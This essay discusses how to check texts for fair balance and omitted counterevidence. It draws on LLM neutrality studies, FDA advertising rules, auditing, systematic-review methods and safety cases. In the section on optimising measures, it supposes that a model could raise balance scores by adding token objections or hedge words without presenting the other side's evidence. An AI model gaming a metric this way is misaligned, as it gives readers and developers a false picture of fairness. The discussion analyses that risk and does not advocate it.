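The models tested in *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) could not reliably apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. If they could, a checker might not need a formula. They had to label sentences as biased or neutral. Half were originals that Wikipedia editors had since rewritten to make them neutral, and half were the rewritten versions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best combination of model and instructions reached about 64%. Giving the models the text of the policy made no clear difference, and different models made different kinds of mistake. Without examples to follow, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased.

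Newer models have done somewhat better. *Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia* (Ahamed, Wang and Matthews, 2026) used 400 sentences from the same collection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 69% correctly when given the policy with explanations. When told only to classify each sentence, it labelled 378 neutral and did barely better than chance. The two studies used different samples, so the gap between 64% and 69% is only a rough measure of progress.

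Part of the difficulty may come from the labels, which record what particular editors did. People also find the task hard, and in earlier research that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, they identified the biased word in a sentence 37% of the time. Paid raters judged a model's rewrites more neutral than the editors' in 70% of comparisons, so the public and experienced editors may not share a standard.

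More importantly, both studies tested wording rather than due weight. Johnson and colleagues consider due weight as important as tone but often much harder to assess.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had models rate encyclopedia articles for neutrality on a five-point scale, using a definition that includes presenting significant views "fairly and proportionally". The researchers chose models from several developers to reduce the risk of a shared political slant. When they reworded the instructions, 86.25% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. That stability helps, but a model without information about how prominent each view is among the sources could still make the same error every time.

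### Can rules about presentation help?

US regulations require advertisements for prescription drugs to strike a fair balance between information about a drug's effectiveness and information about its risks. People can easily disagree about whether an advertisement does that, so the regulations also include features anyone can observe, such as typography, layout, contrast and headlines, for comparing how prominent the two kinds of information are.

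In 2023, the FDA added more specific standards for the statement of major risks in television and radio advertisements. The statement has to use language consumers can readily understand, and the speaker has to deliver it at least as clearly as the rest of the advertisement, including in volume and pace. On television, it has to be spoken and shown in readable text at the same time. The advertiser can't accompany it with distracting sounds or images.

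Most of these standards are much easier to check than "fair balance". They also cover tricks that word counts miss, such as reading the side effects quickly over pictures of a family picnic. A similar rule for the tutoring leaflet might require the sentence about the seven trials to appear next to the claim about the gains, in the same size type.

The specific standards supplement the broad one without replacing it because they govern how an advertiser presents the major risks, not which risks are major. For an approved drug, the official labelling already lists the risks and regulators have reviewed it, but the tutoring leaflet has no such list to draw on.

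### Would optimising these measures produce fair texts?

Developers use measures of balance to change their systems as well as to evaluate them. OpenAI describes its test as a way to track and improve objectivity, and Anthropic rewards Claude during training for answers that fit traits such as discussing politics fairly. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity to evaluate a method for producing fairer summaries. When developers use a score as a goal, it matters whether a system can raise that score without making its texts fairer.

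Li and colleagues' results suggest that a summary can score well on balance without being useful. For comparison, they made summaries by picking sentences from the documents at random. On all five of their datasets, these summaries had an average Equal Coverage score at least as good as every language model's. A random sentence often has little in common with the other documents, so coverage is low for every group and differs little between groups.

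Huang and colleagues saw a related side effect when they instructed models to summarise the news fairly. Detailed step-by-step instructions gave the most consistent improvements overall, but in all three model families the resulting summaries mentioned fewer of the people and organisations in the articles. A summary can become more even by leaving out some of the people whose views make the subject contentious.

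Other measures would be just as easy to satisfy superficially. A model could pass DeepTRACE by adding one token objection to every answer. Anthropic's measure of opposing views checks for qualifications such as "however" and "although", which a model could add without presenting the other side's best evidence.

A word count can't distinguish padding from improvement. The 100-word tutoring text could meet the 30/70 target if the writer padded the section on the seven trials to 210 words with the names of schools and the dates of visits. It would also meet the target almost exactly if the writer cut the whole text to 14 words: "Three trials found gains. Seven other trials of the same programme found no gains." The short version gives readers what they need to work out the correct odds.

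The measures can still be useful despite these problems. If a system gives one-sided answers to 95% of contested questions, some readers would learn from even a token objection that there is another side to look up. Using several measures together would help, because a trick that satisfies one may fail another. Developers could also keep some measures out of training and use them to check whether the improvement carries over.

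Another option is to ask readers, though the result depends on what they are asked. Harrison (2025) reports on research led by the political economist Andrew Hall, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers on contentious topics. Agreement across party lines is harder to dismiss than a complaint from one side, but it still reflects how the answers seem to people, who may not know what the evidence supports.

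A more direct test would be to ask readers what they concluded. One group could read the tutoring text and estimate the chance that the programme works, while another group did the same after reading all ten trial reports. If the first group said 90% and the second said 1%, the text would be misleading regardless of its word counts. This would test emphasis by its effect on readers, so padding the text would help only if it changed their estimates. But the test would be slow and expensive, and someone would still have to find the ten reports first.

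## How do auditors, systematic reviewers and safety engineers check for what is missing?

Auditors, systematic reviewers and safety engineers regularly have to vouch that nothing important is missing from a company's accounts, a collection of trials or a list of hazards. They can't inspect everything, so each profession has settled on places to look and records to keep. Some publicly known failures in each profession show where these methods don't work.

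### Which way should a test run?

Managers who publish a company's financial statements make claims about them, explicitly or implicitly. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator that oversees the auditors of listed companies, sorts these claims, called *assertions*, into five kinds. *Existence or occurrence* means that the company's assets and debts exist and that the recorded transactions took place. *Completeness* means that the financial statements include every transaction and account "that should be presented". Accounting rules determine what should be presented, so an auditor starts with a better-defined domain than someone checking a text about tutoring.

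Auditors test in opposite directions to check that recorded items are real and that none are missing. Suppose a company's ledger lists 40 unpaid bills. To check that they are real, an auditor picks some of them and asks for the invoice and delivery note behind each one. This can expose an invented bill, but not one the company left out of the ledger, because the auditor is picking only from the 40 listed. To find an omitted bill, the auditor has to start from another source, such as a supplier's statement of what the company owes, and look for the matching entry in the ledger.

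*Application and Other Explanatory Material*, guidance from the Australian standard-setter AUASB, draws the same contrast. Auditors test existence by selecting from items in the accounts, and completeness by selecting from items they expect to find there. Elsewhere AUASB notes that testing recorded debts is not relevant to whether a company has understated what it owes. Better starting points include suppliers' statements, unpaid invoices, records of deliveries with no matching invoice, and payments made after the end of the year. For example, a January payment may settle a December debt that was never entered in the ledger.

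| Start from | Look for a match in | What this can find |
|---|---|---|
| An entry in the ledger | Invoices and delivery notes | False entries |
| A supplier's statement | The ledger | Missing entries |
| A claim in the tutoring text | The trial reports | False claims |
| A trial in a register | The tutoring text | Omitted trials |

Checking each claim in a text against the evidence doesn't reveal what the text omits, however many claims are checked. PCAOB guidance on sampling warns that an auditor can test every transaction and still miss a major error by choosing the wrong procedure. Its example is that asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books won't reveal debts that aren't in the books. Software now lets auditors test whole ledgers instead of samples, but even a test of every recorded bill covers only the bills that were recorded. The IAASB, which sets international auditing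 standards, has proposed revising its standards on audit evidence and on responding to risk, partly to address new technology (IAASB, 2026).

Checking a text for omissions requires a second record, which should be independent of the writer. A list of trials supplied by the writer may have the same gaps as the text. For the same reason, auditors who use a company's own reports as evidence have to test whether those reports are complete, or test the controls meant to keep them complete.

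Auditors can also ask directly whether something has been left out. A company might record a sale but secretly promise the customer a refund, so the auditor can ask the customer in writing to confirm that no such "side agreement" exists. For the tutoring text, a checker could ask the funder whether it paid for any other trials. This is useful because the funder would know about other trials and has less reason than the writer to hide them. Asking the writer would give much weaker evidence. Under AUASB's guidance, enquiries alone are ordinarily not enough to show that a major error is absent.

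These checks still require judgment. Auditors aim for *reasonable assurance*, meaning a low enough risk of approving accounts that contain a major error. The AUASB calls deciding when they have enough evidence "a matter of professional judgement". Auditors also have to consider whether errors that are minor individually are major together, which at least addresses the problem of the seven trials that each looked minor.

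Auditors don't always check completeness well. ACCA, an international accountancy body, called it a "common issue" in its reviews of auditors' work. A determined company can also defeat the tests. NMC Health, a hospital group based in the United Arab Emirates and one of the 100 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, collapsed in 2020 after disclosing more than $4 billion of hidden debt. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for every year from 2012 to 2018.

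Gulf News' *NMC fraud* reports that an Abu Dhabi court found in November 2026 that NMC had about $3.9 billion of unreported debt at the end of 2018, in addition to the $2.0 billion it reported. About two-thirds of its debt was missing from its accounts. The judge found that people at NMC had kept two sets of books and manipulated the ledgers to hide the borrowing from EY. The court held the founder and the former chief executive liable for fraudulent trading. Eastern Eye's *NMC founder BR Shetty found liable in $5.4bn fraud case* reports that both deny wrongdoing and are considering an appeal.

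It remains unsettled whether a competent audit would have found the debt. NMC's administrators sued EY for negligence, and EY argued that NMC's senior staff had concealed the fraud from it. The National's *NMC Health withdraws £2bn UK lawsuit against EY* (2026) reports that the two sides settled after the trial but before the judgment, with no admission of liability. The investment firm Muddy Waters had publicly questioned NMC's finances in December 2019. As a short-seller, it profits when a share price falls, so it had a strong reason to look for omissions, as does an opponent who gets credit for finding them.

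### How do reviewers look for missing trials?

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study that meets stated criteria, and they often combine the results statistically in a *meta-analysis*. They usually write a *protocol* first, setting out the question, the kinds of study they will accept and where they will search. Many publish it in a register such as PROSPERO, so readers can compare the finished review with the plan. If the researchers planned to include all trials of a programme but dropped seven, readers can spot the change and ask why.

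Under PRISMA 2020, a widely used reporting guideline, reviewers should publish the full search strategy for each database and name the studies that seemed to qualify but were excluded, with the reasons. Another team can then repeat the search and challenge the exclusions. These records help check most of the narrower claims that a global claim can be split into, but they don't establish the adequacy claim, that the search would have found anything major.

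Trial registers are closer to a supplier's statement. Researchers are supposed to register a trial before they know its results, so the entry remains even if the results are disappointing and nobody publishes them. A reviewer can start from the register and look for the matching report.

Reviewers long had tools for suspecting that results were missing, but little guidance on whether the gaps mattered to their conclusions. Page, Sterne and colleagues (2023), in *ROB-ME*, offer a structured way to judge this. The name stands for "risk of bias due to missing evidence", and the method has four steps:

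1. Choose which meta-analyses to assess, and define which studies and results belong in each.
2. List the eligible studies in a table and record whether each has a usable result. Compare registers and protocols with published reports to find results that researchers planned but didn't report.
3. Consider whether the search may have missed other studies because of what they found.
4. Answer eight questions about each meta-analysis, and use the answers to rate its risk of bias as low, high or "some concerns".

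Half of the eight questions concern results missing from studies that the reviewers have identified, which Page and colleagues call "known unknowns". The other half concern "unknown unknowns", additional studies or results that may exist.

In the earlier tutoring example, journals published only the three trials that found gains, while a register listed four more. A reviewer who searches both can make a table of seven trials with four results left blank, then ask why each is missing. One team may never have measured test scores, which wouldn't suggest bias. But all four may have measured them, found no gains and not reported that. Even without the four results, the reviewer can see that they could reverse the conclusion.

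The last three trials, which are only in the funder's files, don't appear in the table. To detect missing trials like these, reviewers have to rely on indirect signs, such as a *funnel plot*, which shows each study's result against its precision. Small studies should give widely scattered results, so if nearly all the small ones are favourable, some unfavourable ones may be missing. However, a lopsided plot can have other causes, and three points are far too few to show a pattern. Page and colleagues expect the table to be the most valuable part of the method, because reviewers can estimate the effect of particular missing results more easily than the effect of an unknown number of missing studies.

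Page and colleagues expect that most reviews could be missing studies, except those that accept only studies identified before anyone knew the results, for example by requiring registration in advance. This restriction gives the review a finite set of eligible studies and prevents researchers from deciding which trials belong in it once the results are known. However, a review that requires registration must ignore every unregistered trial, including good ones.

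The best rating, low risk of bias, means that missing evidence is unlikely to have biased the result. A reviewer can give it while accepting that some trials are missing, so it is a weaker claim than "no major counterevidence is omitted". A rating of this kind seems a better model for a checker's verdict than true or false.

### How many trials did both searches miss?

Reviewers can sometimes estimate how much they have missed by comparing two searches. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later catches another batch. If half the fish in the second batch are marked, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

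Suppose one search finds eight tutoring trials and another finds six, with five in common. Together they have found 8 + 6 − 5 = 9 trials. Of the six in the second search, the first had already found five, so it seems to find about five-sixths of the trials that exist. If eight trials are five-sixths of the total, the total is 9.6:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{8 \times 6}{5} = 9.6$$

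Here *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of trials that each search found, *m* is the number that both found, and $\hat{N}$ is the estimated total.

| | Second search found it | Second search missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First search found it | 5 | 3 |
| First search missed it | 1 | 0.6 (estimated) |

The estimate suggests that the two searches missed less than one trial between them. Kastner and colleagues proposed in 2009 that reviewers could use such estimates to decide when to stop searching. With numbers this small, one trial more or less in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. If the searches had only four trials in common, they would have found ten of an estimated 12 trials.

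A more serious problem, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, is that the calculation assumes the searches are independent and every trial is about equally easy to find. Suppose seven more trials are sitting unpublished in filing cabinets, which neither search covers. The searches would still return eight and six trials with five in common, so the estimate would still be 9.6. The method estimates the number of trials that searches of this kind could find, and the result doesn't indicate whether others exist.

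The estimate can also go wrong when the hidden trials are merely hard to find. Suppose ten trials are published and ten are unpublished. Each search has a 90% chance of finding any published trial and a 10% chance of finding any unpublished one, and the searches are otherwise independent. On average, each search finds ten trials, and 8.2 of them are found by both. Using those averages, the estimated total is (10 × 10)/8.2, or about 12.2, instead of 20. The overlap is large because both searches find most of the published trials, so the searches look more thorough than they are.

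Searches that deliberately cover different places cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If a search of journals finds eight trials, a search of the funder's files finds six, and they share only one, the formula gives 8 × 6 / 1 = 48 trials. The small overlap may just mean that trials in the journals are rarely also in those files. The same two searches rarely both find as many trials as possible and give a reliable estimate, because the first goal calls for different sources and the second needs sources that overlap naturally.

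### Do structured questions make reviewers agree?

ROB-ME uses small questions to reach a broader rating, so it matters whether different people answer them the same way. Page and colleagues advise that at least two people complete the assessment independently and then resolve any disagreements. They collected written feedback from 12 reviewers, six of whom had tried the method, but did not measure how often users reached the same rating.

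There is more evidence on RoB 2, a related tool for judging whether the result of a single randomised trial is biased. Reviewers use it to check whether researchers picked a favourable result from several analyses, but not to look for missing trials. They answer detailed questions in five areas, called *domains*, such as how researchers assigned people to treatments and whether outcome data are missing. The answers lead to a rating for each domain, and the overall rating is normally no better than the worst domain rating.

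Minozzi and colleagues (2020) had four people independently apply RoB 2 to one outcome from each of 70 trials. They measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for individual domains ranged from 0.04 for departures from the intended treatment to 0.45 for the randomisation process, and it was only 0.16 for the overall rating. Structure therefore helped raters agree on some of the narrower questions, but produced little agreement on the overall rating.

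The rule for combining domains may explain some of this. Suppose a trial deserves a "low risk" rating in all five domains, and two reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly raising a concern in any one domain. They will agree on a given domain 82% of the time. But a reviewer rates the trial low risk overall only if they raise no concerns, which happens 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the two will agree on the overall rating only about 52% of the time. A checker who uses the weakest-link rule can expect the same difficulty, because one mistaken judgment can change the final verdict.

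Better instructions can help reviewers agree. In a 2022 study, Minozzi and colleagues found essentially no agreement on overall ratings at first, but agreement became moderate after the team wrote detailed instructions for the topic under review. The team had in effect settled some hard judgments in advance, as someone does when writing a reference set. Another team could settle them differently, and reviewers who follow the same instructions can make the same mistakes.

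Using a language model doesn't automatically solve the problem. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 2's RoB 2 ratings of 100 trials with those in published Cochrane reviews. Agreement (kappa) was 0.22 for the overall rating and between 0.10 and 0.31 for the domains, with the lowest figure for selective reporting. Claude 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may do considerably better. Judging by the other studies, reviewers also often disagree among themselves, so even a perfect model might not have scored very highly.

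### How do engineers know they have listed every hazard?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers often organise it by hazard. For an insulin pump, they might argue that the pump can't deliver too much insulin, can't deliver too little without sounding an alarm, and keeps working when the main battery fails. From these claims they conclude that the pump is safe.

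The conclusion doesn't follow if the casing can overheat and burn the patient. The argument also needs a claim that the engineers have identified every serious hazard, and another about how the hazards interact. For instance, dimming the pump's screen to save power could solve the battery problem but make a patient misread the dose. Each hazard might still look well controlled when checked separately.

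Engineers can look for hazards systematically with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies a list of guide words to each part of a design. For the flow of insulin in a pump, the words "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" prompt the team to ask what would happen if the flow stopped, became too fast or too slow, or went backwards. An outsider can check whether the team applied every word to every part on the diagram. But a team that considered only the flow of insulin might never ask about the temperature of the casing.

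Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out *Assurance 2.0*, a stricter approach to safety cases, in a 2020 manifesto of that name. It requires engineers to state and justify the extra claims that make each step of the argument valid. The claim that the list of hazards is complete then becomes a *side-claim* with its own evidence, such as a record of the HAZOP and of accidents with similar pumps. Bloomfield and Rushby want the case to be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the decision to accept it.

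To test this, reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument may fail. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024), Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby explain how to add these doubts to the case and investigate them. A reviewer of the insulin pump might attach "the casing could burn the patient" to the side-claim about hazards. The engineers could refute it with temperature tests, or confirm it and add a cut-out switch. They could also leave a doubt unresolved if the remaining risk is small enough to accept. The case keeps a record of refuted doubts, so later reviewers can see why earlier reviewers dismissed them.

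A similar record would improve a check for omissions. The checker could list the possible omissions it investigated, such as unpublished trials, low attendance and tests marked by a firm with a stake in the results, along with what it found, instead of marking "no major counterevidence is omitted" as true. Readers could then suggest other possibilities.

Critics doubt that safety cases make people look hard enough for problems. Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find supporting evidence and overlook the rest, so they should try to show that it is unsafe. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people, supports this worry. The aircraft's safety case had not dealt properly with the fire risk that probably caused the loss. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that people who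 worked on the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because Nimrods had flown for decades. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

Both criticisms predate Assurance 2.0, and defeaters partly address them by giving reviewers a place to record doubts and requiring engineers to respond. But somebody still has to think of each defeater, and engineers who share an assumption are unlikely to question it. Counting refuted defeaters doesn't help much either, since a team that has refuted 50 may have missed the same important one as a team that has refuted five.

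Researchers also disagree about measuring confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use probability as one way to assess a case, after checking that its logic is sound. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed earlier proposals for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that the methods could give implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system. This is a good reason not to summarise a check for omissions as "93% complete", though it doesn't refute Assurance 2.0, which came later and doesn't rest on a single number.

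Requiring strict logic also has a limit. It turns doubt about the pump into doubt about whether the list of hazards is complete, which makes the doubt easier to see but doesn't reduce it.

### What does following the procedure prove?

Auditors, systematic reviewers and safety engineers largely replace the claim that nothing is missing with claims about the procedure they followed. An auditor reports comparing suppliers' statements with the ledger, rather than claiming that the company has no other debts. Reviewers list the databases and registers they searched for trials, and safety engineers list the guide words they applied to every part to look for hazards. Other people can check these claims, repeat the work and identify who skipped steps. They can also improve the procedure after a failure, whereas an expert's overall impression is much harder to correct.

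But people can follow a procedure perfectly and still miss something major. If they find nothing missing, how much that tells you depends on whether a missing item would have left a trace in the places they checked. Auditors are often in the strongest position, because suppliers want to be paid and keep their own records of what they are owed. Reviewers can rely on registers to the extent that researchers use them. Engineers working on a new kind of machine may have the least to go on, because there are no records of accidents that haven't happened yet. Someone checking the tutoring text is placed much like a reviewer, while someone checking a text about the possible effects of a new technology is closer to the engineers.

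A checker could learn how reliable a procedure is by auditing some of its results. Suppose 200 texts pass, and experts then spend several days on each of 50 chosen at random, finding a major omission in five. The procedure seems to miss a major omission in about one approved text in ten. The true rate is probably higher, because the experts will miss some too, and it may differ for other subjects. Even so, readers learn far more from this estimate than from a statement that the checker searched four databases.

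Such a figure can become out of date once writers know how the procedure works. If checkers always search one register under the programme's name, its publisher could run future trials under another name, and the search would miss them even if the checker followed every step correctly. Checkers could make this harder by varying their sources without warning, or by asking people the publisher doesn't control, such as the schools that took part.
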